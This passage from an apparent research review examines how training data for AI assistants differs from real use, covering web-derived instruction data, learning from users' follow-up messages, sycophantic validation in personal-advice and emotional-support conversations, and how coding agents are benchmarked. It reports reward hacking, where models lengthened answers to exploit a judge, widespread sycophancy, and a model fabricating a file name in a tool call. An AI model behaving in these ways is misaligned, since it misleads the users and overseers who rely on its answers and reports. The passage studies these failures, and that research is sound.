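Some evidence suggests that a model needs very little instruction data of any kind. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tuned a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, largely from web forums, and obtained a capable assistant. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) found that training on responses alone, without the instructions, can be enough to make a model follow instructions. Patel and colleagues cite both papers for the view that knowledge comes mostly from pre-training, so instruction tuning mainly teaches a model how to respond.

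If this is right, a developer can train an assistant to answer ordinary questions without a representative sample of users' requests. The assistant may still respond poorly to some kinds of requests, because a thousand good answers to complete questions contain few examples of what to do when a question is incomplete or when the user's third message contradicts the first.

Web-derived tasks can also improve a specific skill. Chang and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on procedures that How2Mine extracted from web pages. Each model wrote steps towards a goal, and a judge compared them with the steps on the page. The model received a reward if the judge found no mistake or omission serious enough to prevent success. Scores on the researchers' how-to test rose by 10 to 13 points. Across 12 other tests, each model's average score rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and the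 largest drop by any model on a single test was 2.8 points.

The reward was essential, since training the models to reproduce the web page's steps didn't improve those that had already been instruction-tuned, perhaps because copying one valid procedure is different from learning to avoid serious mistakes. Chang and colleagues also had to reward responses for staying close to the reference length. Without this, the models wrote 34% to 53% more than the reference and made large gains, apparently by exploiting the judge's preference for length.

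The how-to test came from How2Mine, the same pipeline that produced the training data, so it leaves out software questions and the other requests that the pipeline removes. On AlpacaEval, which covers a wider range of requests, the gains were only 0.3 to 3.0 points. The experiment shows that the web can supply useful training tasks for a common kind of request, but it doesn't show that the improvement extends to the how-to requests that How2Mine excludes.

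### Learning from follow-up messages

Logs also contain users' reactions, which web-derived pairs usually lack. A user who writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" has shown what the first response lacked. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations and found that more than half of the later ones contained feedback, most of it negative.

When Liu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B by rewarding responses that users had praised and discouraging ones they had criticised, its MT-Bench scores barely changed and its WildBench scores fell. One problem is that some users praise a model for doing something it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the messages that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's rules.

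Liu and colleagues then selected responses that users had criticised, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them to address the criticism, and trained models to give the rewritten response to the original request. The control was a set of randomly chosen requests that GPT-4o-mini answered without seeing any feedback. Using the feedback improved MT-Bench scores in three of four comparisons but lowered WildBench scores in all four. The largest drop was for Mistral-7B trained on WildChat, which scored 31.8 with the feedback and 56.2 with the control data.

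They suggest that WildBench's requests are clearer and more detailed, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes makes it follow such requests less closely. This seems plausible, because if a user asks for a short summary and then decides they want more detail, the training example pairs the request for a short summary with a long summary.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, obtained better results with a method that doesn't rewrite the response. The model calculates the probability of each token in the original response twice, once normally and once with the user's next message included as a hint. If x is the conversation so far, o is the next message, and y is the response, the training signal for token i is

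A(i) = log [ p(y(i) | x, o, earlier tokens) / p(y(i) | x, earlier tokens) ]

Training makes a token more likely if A(i) is positive and less likely if it is negative. In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes but adds a sentence, and the user complains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first extra word had a probability of 0.20 before the model saw the complaint and 0.05 afterwards. A(i) for that word is log(0.05/0.20), or about −1.4, so training makes it less likely. The "YES" can keep its probability because the user didn't object to it.

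Kleine Buening and colleagues applied this to 14,000 WildChat conversations that contained follow-up messages. AlpacaEval scores rose for all four models they tested, from 37.9 to 46.1 for Qwen3-4B and by 0.9 to 2.6 points for the others. Scores on a test of following precise instructions rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points. The main exception was a set of hard, mostly technical prompts, on which Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The tests didn't include WildBench, where Liu and colleagues saw losses, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Follow-up messages seem to contain useful information, but a model can easily learn the wrong things from them.

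### Does the effect depend on model size?

The 2025 and 2026 experiments described here, apart from the simulated users, trained models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters. InstructGPT had 175 billion, but the academic collections in that comparison were very different from current web-derived data.

Patel and colleagues repeated their main experiment at three model sizes. Compared with pre-training on ordinary web text, FineInstructions raised MixEval scores by 13.4 points at 300 million parameters, 9.0 at 1.8 billion and 9.6 at 7 billion. Its AlpacaEval win rate fell as size increased, from 65.1% to 63.6% to 59.0%. On MT-Bench-101, a test of open-ended requests scored out of 10, it was ahead at the two smaller sizes but slightly behind at 7 billion, scoring 4.3 against 4.4. The advantage on open-ended requests may therefore shrink as models grow, though three sizes are too few to predict the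 results for much larger models.

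## What does the mismatch mean for requests for emotional support?

Requests for emotional support make up a few percent of what people send to general assistants, but they come from a great many people. Assistants tend to agree too readily when answering them. Web-derived tasks may contribute to this problem, but there is better evidence that preference training does, the stage in which a model learns to give the responses that people rate highly.

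### Why the estimates disagree

In 2025, the *Harvard Business Review* published Marc Zao-Sanders's ranking of what people use generative AI for, based on online posts. "Therapy and companionship" came first. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play. They suggest that the ranking was unrepresentative because it drew on sources such as Reddit, Quora and online articles.

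The two results are closer than they look. Zao-Sanders explains in *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI* (2025) that his top use accounts for only about 4% of his data. He divided the data into well over 100 uses, which average less than 1% each, so 4% was enough to rank first. At least 20 of his top 100 uses concern writing, and if he had counted those as one use, writing might well have ranked first.

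People also choose what to post about. Zao-Sanders argues that posts show what people feel strongly about, and that an alias lets them discuss things they would otherwise keep private. Someone who got through a divorce with a chatbot's help is more likely to write about it than someone who used one to shorten an email. But coding's share of his data is also about twice its share of OpenAI's (8% against 4.2%), so strong feelings are probably not the whole explanation.

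According to Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), 2.9% of about 4.5 million Claude.ai conversations were "affective", meaning that an emotional or psychological need motivated them. Most of these involved relationship advice or coaching, which could be as practical as planning a job search. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

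A later study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), found that users asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of conversations. This study used a different definition and filtered its sample for unique users, which gave heavy users less weight, so its figure doesn't mean that emotional use doubled. More than half of the guidance conversations were about health or careers, and 12% (about 0.7% of the whole sample) were about relationships.

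Surveys, which count people, give much higher figures. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) cites one survey in which 30% of teenagers reported talking to an AI instead of real people for "serious conversations", and another in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had used AI for relationship advice.

| Source | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
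| Zao-Sanders | Online posts and articles | About 4% on therapy and companionship |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages | 1.9% on relationships and personal reflection |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude.ai conversations | 2.9% affective |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude.ai conversations, filtered for unique users | About 6% seeking personal guidance |
| Survey cited by Cheng, Lee and colleagues | Teenagers | 30% talk to an AI instead of real people for serious conversations |

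Even if 30% of people have had a serious personal conversation with an assistant, those conversations may account for just 2% of messages. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people each send 200 messages, and that 300 of them each send 10 of those messages in a serious personal conversation. Then 30% of the people have had such a conversation, but only 3,000 of the 200,000 messages, or 1.5%, belong to one.

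OpenAI's estimates for the most serious conversations show a similar effect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives both units:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

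The shares of users are three to seven times the shares of messages. The definitions in the first row also differ, since the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that small changes in method can greatly alter estimates of such rare events.

Growth is easier to see when researchers follow the same people. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2026) covers 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, taken from the ChatGPT histories of 300 regular users who had requested their data under European privacy law. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1%. Between an early GPT-3.5 model and GPT-4o, health topics grew by 33% and mental-health topics by 19%, and more participants came to treat ChatGPT as a companion. The participants were paid volunteers with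 at least 100 conversations each, and people who wanted to keep their histories private could decline to take part, so the trend is more informative than the exact shares.

### Support requests filed under other topics

OpenAI's classifier gives each message one category, but many support requests fit more than one. If a user wants help wording a message to a sister they haven't spoken to in years, the classifier may label it as personal writing. A question about lying awake with worry could go under health and self-care, which OpenAI treats as practical guidance. Health and self-care makes up 5.7% of ChatGPT use, and relationships and reflection makes up 1.9%. The combined 7.6% includes gym plans and skincare, so support requests in these two categories make up somewhere between 1.9% and 7.6% of use.

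Anthropic's 2.9% figure also misses some conversations. Before looking for affective conversations, Anthropic removed those about creating content, such as stories and fictional dialogues, so a user who works through a parent's death by writing a story about it wouldn't count. It also removed role play with fewer than four messages from the user. But its counselling category includes therapists who use Claude to draft clinical documents. Anthropic reports that human checkers also struggled to sort these conversations cleanly.

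The label can also depend on which part of a conversation a researcher looks at, because longer coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, although the user hadn't come for that. Both companies also excluded children from their figures as far as possible, whereas the respondents to the survey about serious conversations were teenagers.

### A forum post and a private conversation

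Someone who asks a forum for advice about a quarrel usually tells the whole story at once, because strangers need it to reply. Several people answer, they may disagree, and readers vote on the replies. The poster can ignore a harsh reply but can't easily stop others from agreeing with it.

In a private conversation, the same person might start with "am I being too sensitive?" and mention only ten messages later that they read their partner's texts. Only the assistant replies, and if the user dislikes the reply, they can object, add details that favour their side, or start again. A training pair made from the forum thread has none of these features.

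The assistant also influences where the conversation goes. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which a participant followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, most noticeably after the release of GPT-4o. The later messages in such a conversation depend partly on the assistant's earlier ones, so no forum post could contain them.

### How assistants answer forum posts

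Much of the research on the personal advice assistants give uses posts from Reddit, where human replies are available for comparison. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for social sycophancy, which they define as excessive protection of the user's self-image. An assistant can protect that self-image by affirming the user or by avoiding saying anything that might challenge them.

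For each prompt p, a judge model gives a response a score s(p) of 1 if it shows a particular behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. A model's overall score on N prompts is

S = (1/N) Σ [s_model(p) − s_human(p)]

A score of zero means that the model shows the behaviour as often as the people who replied. On 3,027 open-ended advice questions, the models showed all three behaviours far more often:

| Behaviour | Models | People |
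|---|---|---|
| Validating the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoiding direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

The human figures describe how people reply online and aren't a target. A friend comforting someone after a bereavement would presumably offer validation more than 22% of the time. Cheng, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the right amount depends on the situation, so they also used posts for which affirmation is harder to defend. Some came from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, gives the example of a visitor to a park without bins who left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The Reddit reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention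 to clean up.

A model might disagree with Reddit because it has different moral standards. To test this, the researchers took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit had sided with the poster and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. A model with consistent standards should side with only one of the two people. On average, the models told both sides they weren't at fault in 48% of the conflicts.

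Clearing both people in this test could be reasonable if GPT-4o softened the offence when it rewrote the posts from the wrongdoer's side. The result also may not hold for newer kinds of model. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week student project, found less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers.

Tests with factual questions are a poor substitute for tests with requests for personal advice. Of the eight models in the earlier version of the study, Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least socially sycophantic and GPT-4o was among the most. Other researchers had found the reverse when they measured whether models gave in to users' false claims. A developer who checks only whether an assistant holds its ground on facts could therefore choose the worse model for personal advice.

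### What agreement does to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models explicitly endorsed what a user had done. On general advice questions, people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time. The models' rate was 47 percentage points higher on average, and according to The Decoder, even the smallest gap was 38 points. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about deception, self-harm, irresponsibility and other problematic behaviour.

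The researchers then tested the effect on people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a conflict, imagined themselves as the person asking, and saw a reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's actions. In another, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up one version of the chatbot to endorse users about as often as commercial models do, and another to endorse them less often.

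In the live conversations, participants who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were at least roughly twice as large in the experiment with imagined conflicts, so having people read a single reply to someone else's story may overstate the effect of discussing their own. The live experiment measured intentions after one conversation about a fairly minor conflict, not what people later did.

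An exploratory analysis found that the agreeable chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view, which may help explain the effect. Participants nevertheless rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

### Failures that develop over several turns

Anthropic's 2026 study measured sycophancy in users' conversations with Claude. A classifier checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, and praised users' ideas only when they deserved it. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of all guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

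The 9% can't be compared directly with the 48% from Reddit conflicts. The models were different, and in the Reddit test the right answer was always to disagree with one of the two sides, whereas many people who ask Claude for guidance have done nothing wrong. Anthropic also used one of its own models as the grader. Relationships were a difficult subject in both sources. In the Reddit-based study, models validated users more often on romantic relationships than on other topics, although human commenters did too.

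Users disagreed with Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users disagreed and 9% of those where they didn't. Anthropic says the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations is driven by this combination of more frequent disagreement and more sycophancy in response to it, but that explains very little by itself. If disagreement has the same effect on every subject, the expected rate is 0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% = 10.9% for relationships and 0.15 × 18% + 0.85 × 9% = 10.4% elsewhere. The difference is half a point, far less than the 16 points between relationships and the overall average. Anthropic also mentions that Claude hears only one side of a quarrel, which probably matters more, unless disagreement has an unusually strong effect in relationship conversations.

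Anthropic then tested newer models on real conversations, shared by users through a feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Each new model received part of a conversation with the earlier replies presented as its own, which made it harder for the model to change course. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Choosing conversations in which older models had failed may favour the newer model, because some of those failures were probably due to chance and wouldn't recur on a second attempt.

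OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards for people in danger work well in short conversations but become less reliable in long ones, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a different problem, in which a person expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another, where the model needs to take the first into account.

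In October 2025, OpenAI reported large improvements after further training. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the new GPT-5 model's responses met the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. The figure rose from 27% to 92% for other mental-health emergencies and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. The company estimated that its latest models stayed above 95% reliability in longer conversations. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so scores depend partly on who does the grading.

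OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes tests in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. An ordinary question about a medicine may mean something different if the user sounded hopeless twenty messages earlier. After new training, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in those involving harm to others. OpenAI also introduced short, temporary notes that carry serious warning signs into later conversations. In tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

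OpenAI reports these results as relative improvements without giving the starting rates. A 50% improvement could take safe responses from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and the second result would be much more reassuring. The conversations also imitated high-risk situations, so they show progress on the kinds of danger that OpenAI and its clinical advisers thought to include.

### Web-derived tasks or preference training?

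None of these studies varied the amount of web-derived training while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show that it causes sycophancy. The Reddit comparison is evidence against the simplest version of the idea, that assistants learned to give advice by imitating forum replies. If they had, they should validate users in roughly 22% of cases, not 72%, and give direct guidance most of the time.

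Web-derived tasks could still contribute indirectly, because the pipelines change what they take from forums. Li and colleagues' grading instructions called for low scores for answers that sounded like forum replies, which would remove some blunt advice along with the anecdotes. Instructions written to fit a page also give the assistant few examples in which the best response is to question the request. This might teach it to accept a user's framing, but none of the work described here tested that.

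The evidence about preference training is more direct. In the earlier version of their study, Cheng, Yu and colleagues examined 1,404 personal advice queries from three datasets that developers use for this stage. The preferred response to each query was compared with a rejected one, and the preferred responses contained more emotional validation and indirect language, so a model trained on them would learn to produce both. Larger models weren't consistently less sycophantic than smaller ones, which the researchers take as a sign that something in the later stages of training causes the sycophancy.

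The preferred and rejected responses accepted the user's framing equally often, and they were equally likely to suggest only ways of coping when the user could have changed the situation. These two behaviours could come from the instruction data, from pre-training, or from an effect of preference training that comparing response pairs can't reveal.

Training on logged requests wouldn't solve the problem by itself. About a quarter of the 1,404 queries came from the logs in LMSYS-Chat-1M. In experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants gave higher ratings to the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise. If a developer replaced forum questions with real conversations and rewarded whatever users liked, the assistant would train on more realistic requests but might also flatter people more.

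Anthropic instead used its logs to identify how users put pressure on Claude, for example by criticising its first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail. The researchers then wrote artificial conversations about relationships that followed the same patterns. Claude produced two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles, so users' approval didn't decide which response was better. The model trained on this data was less sycophantic than the earlier one, on other subjects as well as relationships. But the two models differed in many other ways, and Anthropic makes no claim about how much of the improvement came from this data.

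### Rare requests and serious failures

A failure rate treats every mistake as equally bad. To take severity into account, a developer can give each category c a weight h(c) for the harm that a typical failure does:

H = Σ p(c) × f(c) × h(c)

As an invented example, suppose that support requests make up 2% of messages and that the assistant fails on 10% of them and on 3% of all other requests. Support accounts for only about 6% of failures. But if a failed support response does 20 times as much harm as an average failure elsewhere, and that average failure counts as one unit of harm, support contributes 0.02 × 0.10 × 20 = 0.040 units per message, compared with 0.98 × 0.03 × 1 = 0.029 for all other requests. The factor of 20 is a judgement that can't be read from usage logs, but with these failure rates, support causes more than half of the harm whenever the factor is above about 15.

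Small shares also represent many people. Zao-Sanders puts ChatGPT's use in late 2025 at about 800 million people and 20 billion messages a week. By OpenAI's estimates, about 1.2 million of those people showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and about 10 million messages contained some sign of suicidal thoughts.

A random sample of traffic is a poor way to find failures this rare. Among 10,000 messages, only about five would show signs of suicidal thoughts. If the assistant mishandled one in ten of those, the sample would have a 61% chance of containing no failures. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen for their difficulty. Ordinary conversations are easier than the ones in its suicide and self-harm test, so multiplying the 9% failure rate on that test by 10 million messages would overestimate the number of failures.

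Making an assistant more critical can also harm users. Cheng, Yu and colleagues added a request for direct advice, even if critical, to the Reddit posts. Llama 4 Scout then cleared 8% of the people who were in the wrong, down from 34%, but it also told 77% of blameless people that they were in the wrong, up from 38%. For someone who asks whether they were right to leave an abusive partner, being wrongly blamed could be more dangerous than being wrongly cleared.

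## What does the mismatch mean when an assistant is asked to act?

The web has plenty of instructions for tasks that users might ask an agent to do, but few records of anyone doing them, so AI developers have to run or simulate agents to turn web text into training data. In coding, where the evidence is best, the standard tests give an agent more information than programmers usually include in their first message. Training on conversations can improve how a model behaves when it acts, but the ordinary chat data used to train Anthropic's Claude 4 models didn't improve it enough.

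### What a written procedure leaves out

Researchers call the record of an agent's work a trajectory. It contains the user's request, each action the agent took, and what the tool returned. Suppose a user asks an agent to claim back the cost of a hospital visit. A web page may list the steps, such as filling in a form and uploading the invoice. A trajectory might also show events that the page's author had no reason to mention, such as the website rejecting the invoice because the file is too large, the agent compressing it, and the second upload succeeding.

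*Unlocking Implicit Experience* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to look for explicit multi-step workflows in web text and found them in about 14% of roughly 250,000 passages. The researchers acknowledge that these passages contain no explicit agent trajectories, so their pipeline, GEM, uses models to invent them. A model lists the steps in a passage and designs software tools that could perform them. GLM-4.6, a large language model, then writes the whole trajectory in one go, including the user's messages and the tools' outputs. A further pass adds more tools and makes the requests more ambiguous. Automatic checks discard trajectories with invalid tool calls or with values that the conversation doesn't support.

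Training on 10,000 of these trajectories raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, from 28.4% to 44.9% on a test of tool use over several turns. GPT-4.1 scored 38.9% on the same test. On a test that simulates customer service for a retailer, Qwen3-32B's average success rate rose from 43.2% to 55.5%. A model can therefore learn a good deal about using tools from written procedures. But both tests use artificial environments, and GLM-4.6 generated every tool output in the training data, so a live website can return messages unlike any in that data.

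### Replaying tutorials in a browser

*AgentTrek* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) records how real websites respond to an agent's actions. Its pipeline collects tutorials from the web and turns each one into a goal with step-by-step instructions. An agent follows the instructions in a real browser, and a model that can interpret images checks the resulting trajectory. This costs less than paying people to demonstrate tasks. It also recovers some of what How2Mine excluded, because the recording shows what was on the screen at each step.

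The tasks are still limited to those for which somebody wrote a tutorial, which *AutoSurfer* (2026) identifies as a weakness. People have little reason to publish a guide to one company's expenses system, although its employees might gladly have an agent file their expenses. The agent that makes the recording also has step-by-step instructions, so it probably explores less and makes fewer mistakes than one that knows only what the user wants. *TongUI* draws on millions of online tutorials, including videos, so its tasks are more varied but still depend on tutorials.

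Other methods start from the website. *AutoSurfer* works through a site's menus systematically and creates tasks from what it finds. It describes an earlier system, OS-Genesis, which clicks around at random and then has a model write an instruction that fits the clicks. Li and colleagues used the same reversal, but started from web pages instead of recorded actions. Writing the instruction to fit the recorded actions guarantees that the task is possible, but not that anybody would want it done.

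Developers also filter the recordings. *MolmoWeb* (2026) describes a dataset for web agents in which a model judge checks many of the synthetic trajectories and keeps only those it rates as successful. A successful run can still contain a mistake and a correction, so filtering doesn't remove every example of recovery. But it may remove runs in which the agent should have stopped and told the user that the task was impossible.

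### Tasks from code repositories

Public code is a much better source because a repository (a project's files and their history) gives an agent something to work on. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, people report bugs and request features in posts called issues, and developers later change the code in response. SWE-bench, a family of widely used tests for coding agents, takes its tasks from these pairs of issues and code changes.

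Each task contains an issue, a copy of the repository, a reference patch that resolved the issue, and an environment for running the code, with tests that check the agent's solution. The best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 manually checked tasks from 12 Python projects, according to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026). That paper uses tasks of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries to solve the issue and the tests determine the reward. The agent produces its own trajectory and gets real error messages as it works, so nobody has to write one.

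The repository doesn't contain the message that a developer would send to an assistant. An issue is closer to a forum post, since its author is often writing to strangers who maintain the project. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) compares its collection of coding sessions with ten other datasets of agents' work. Eight of the ten record the agents' tool use, but none contains prompts from human users.

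### What developers leave out

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared 718 opening requests from an earlier release of SWE-chat with 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and a harder version, SWE-bench Pro. They had a model sort the contents of each request into categories. For bug reports, the categories were the problem, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the bug, details of the user's system, and anything else. For feature requests, they were the feature, the motivation for it, and other information.

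The developers described only a problem or a feature in 88% of their requests, sometimes with a few extras such as a link or a date. The same was true of 7% of the benchmark problems. About 87% of the developers' requests were casual in tone, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal.

The developers' requests averaged 1,427 characters, which isn't especially short compared with 1,672 to 2,776 for the benchmarks that Kim and colleagues measured. A few long pastes of error messages could account for much of that average. The count also leaves out standing instructions that developers keep in project files, so an agent may have more information about the project than the request contains.

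To find out whether the difference matters, Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark problems to match the style and mix of information in the developers' requests, leaving the code and tests unchanged. The share of tasks solved fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points across seven models, with individual drops ranging from 4.0 to 8.0 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The average drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for feature requests.

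An earlier study, *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), also rewrote issues to resemble developers' messages. Kim and colleagues point out that that study changed several properties at once, so the cause of any drop is hard to identify. They therefore ran a second experiment on four of their models, first changing only the style and then removing one kind of information at a time.

| Change to the request | Average change in tasks solved, in percentage points |
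|---|---|
| Bug fix: casual wording, same information | 0.0 |
| Bug fix: also remove extras, system details and reproduction steps | −1.8 |
| Bug fix: also remove the desired behaviour | −8.0 |
| Feature request: casual wording, same information | −1.8 |
| Feature request: remove the motivation | −3.4 |

None of the changes in style had a statistically significant effect. Removing the desired behaviour hurt the performance of all four models, while removing the motivation had a clear effect on only one. For these tasks, adding typos and dropping the formal tone would make training data more realistic only in the way that matters least.

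Some of the 8-point drop probably reflects agents guessing what the developer wanted more than a lack of coding skill. If a developer writes that a program crashes on empty input, a sensible fix could return an empty result or show a clear error message. The original issue may specify one of these, and the tests may accept only that one. An agent that chose the other would fail. A developer could correct that choice in a sentence, but the experiment didn't allow such a reply.

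The effect on model rankings is less certain. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus. Kim and colleagues report a significant shift of 3.7 points between these two models, but the models' average scores imply a shift of only 1.5 points. The researchers also didn't test the strongest coding models available at the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, which might infer more from the code.

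### What happens after the first message

SWE-chat, the source of those requests, now has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. The developers it covers chose to install a tool that logs their sessions and links them to the resulting code. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Baumann and colleagues warn that these early adopters, working on open-source projects, may not represent other users.

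The most common specific purpose of a prompt was understanding existing code (18.2%), followed by managing versions of the code (12.6%), writing new code (12.1%), and debugging (12.1%). Nearly all SWE-bench problems are bug fixes or feature requests, so they resemble a fairly small part of what developers type. However, these are shares of messages, not of whole projects, and a developer may need to understand the code before asking for a new feature. Another 31.5% of prompts were classified as "other". The classifier saw each prompt without its context, so a reply such as "yes, do that" would be hard to place anywhere else.

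In a quarter of the sessions, the human wrote all the code that was saved to the project, and the agent helped in other ways. A test that grades only the agent's code can't measure that help. In another 41%, the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code. Those sessions introduced 0.47 security flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 where the human wrote everything, though the projects and developers may differ between the two groups. A test of whether a feature works could easily miss such flaws.

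Developers interrupted Claude Code or objected to its work in about half of all turns, but a model judge gave 87.5% of sessions at least 50 points out of 100 for success. An agent that needs one correction fails a test that ends after its first attempt, but its user may be satisfied a few minutes later.

In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) turned logged coding sessions into benchmark tasks. A log can mix several jobs, or spread one job over several conversations, so a model first matches the conversations to the code changes they led to. A second model then writes a complete task description from the developer's instructions and any proposals by the agent that the developer approved. A third model writes tests, which the pipeline checks against deliberately broken solutions and against a model that hasn't seen the correct answer.

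In 87.6% of the resulting tasks, some of the requirements came from messages after the first. This helps explain why the opening requests in Kim and colleagues' sample contain so few requirements. Developers often supply the rest as they go, partly in response to what the agent has done.

The public version has 242 tasks from 61 repositories. The best of 12 combinations of model and harness (the software that gives the model its tools) solved 39.3% of the tasks. Switching only the harness changed a model's score by up to 8.4 points, more than the average effect of rewriting requests in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

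These tasks come from real work, but the pipeline rewrites each one as a single description that gathers requirements from the whole conversation, so the agent never has to handle a partial request or a change of mind. The pipeline also drops jobs that changed fewer than 100 lines of code or needed outside login details. The most common specific purpose in SWE-chat is asking how the code works, which produces no code to test.

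*SWE-Together* (2026) keeps more of the conversation. It draws on SWE-chat and other openly donated sessions, and a simulated user responds to the agent as it works. The realism of the test depends on how well the simulator imitates a developer.

Logged sessions are also becoming part of the web. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 sessions, of which 14,789 come from chat histories found in public GitHub repositories. These files contain the trajectories that ordinary web pages lack, including tool calls and users' objections. A developer could collect them like any other public text. For now, they are few compared with the millions of conversations in WildChat, and they cover only coding.

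### What people use agents for

Coding dominates the available usage data too. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which software engineering made up nearly 50% of agents' tool calls through the company's public API, which lets other companies' programs use its models. TechRadar adds that customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for only a few percentage points.

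Tool calls are a poor measure of how many requests people make. Fixing a bug can take dozens of steps, and the models in Kim and colleagues' main experiment averaged between about 43 and 84 per task. Suppose a coding task takes 40 tool calls and any other task takes 10. If coding accounts for half of all calls, it accounts for only one task in five. The API figures also leave out people who use agents in other companies' products, so they can't be used to work out coding's share of all agentic requests.

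TechRadar also reports that Claude Code was working alone for over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. Those must be unusually long runs, because the median turn with Claude Code in SWE-chat lasted about 20 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes. Most logged agentic exchanges are therefore quick, although the rare long runs may matter more to the people who start them.

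The mix of work is changing quickly. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people and found that the typical task's estimated value, based on comparisons with freelance job postings, rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all of the code grew from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. A test made from requests logged a year ago may already contain too many small jobs.

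### Public chat logs lack the same material

Replacing web text with public chat logs doesn't fill this gap. WildChat contains few agentic requests, which is probably why Sheahan and Carroll's predictions were so poor for agentic misbehaviour.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* by adding other data. Their system looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and then edits the prompt to find the cause. They wanted prompts from real conversations, so they used WildChat, but they supplemented it with three public datasets of transcripts that include tools or system prompts (standing instructions from whoever set up the assistant). The final pool was 91.3% WildChat, 6.2% tool-use data and 2.5% system-prompt data.

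The added tool-use transcripts are synthetic, so they show what a dataset's makers expected agentic requests to look like. They still let researchers study behaviour that a plain chat log can't contain. In one investigation, a model invented a file name for a tool call because its instructions required a particular response and "NO other text". Without that rule, it responded that the file was missing.

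Karvonen and colleagues explain what the mixture contains, then call all of it "WildChat" for the rest of their paper. Anyone who cites a result from it as evidence about real users needs to check which part of the mixture the result came from.

### Does good conduct in chat carry over to action?

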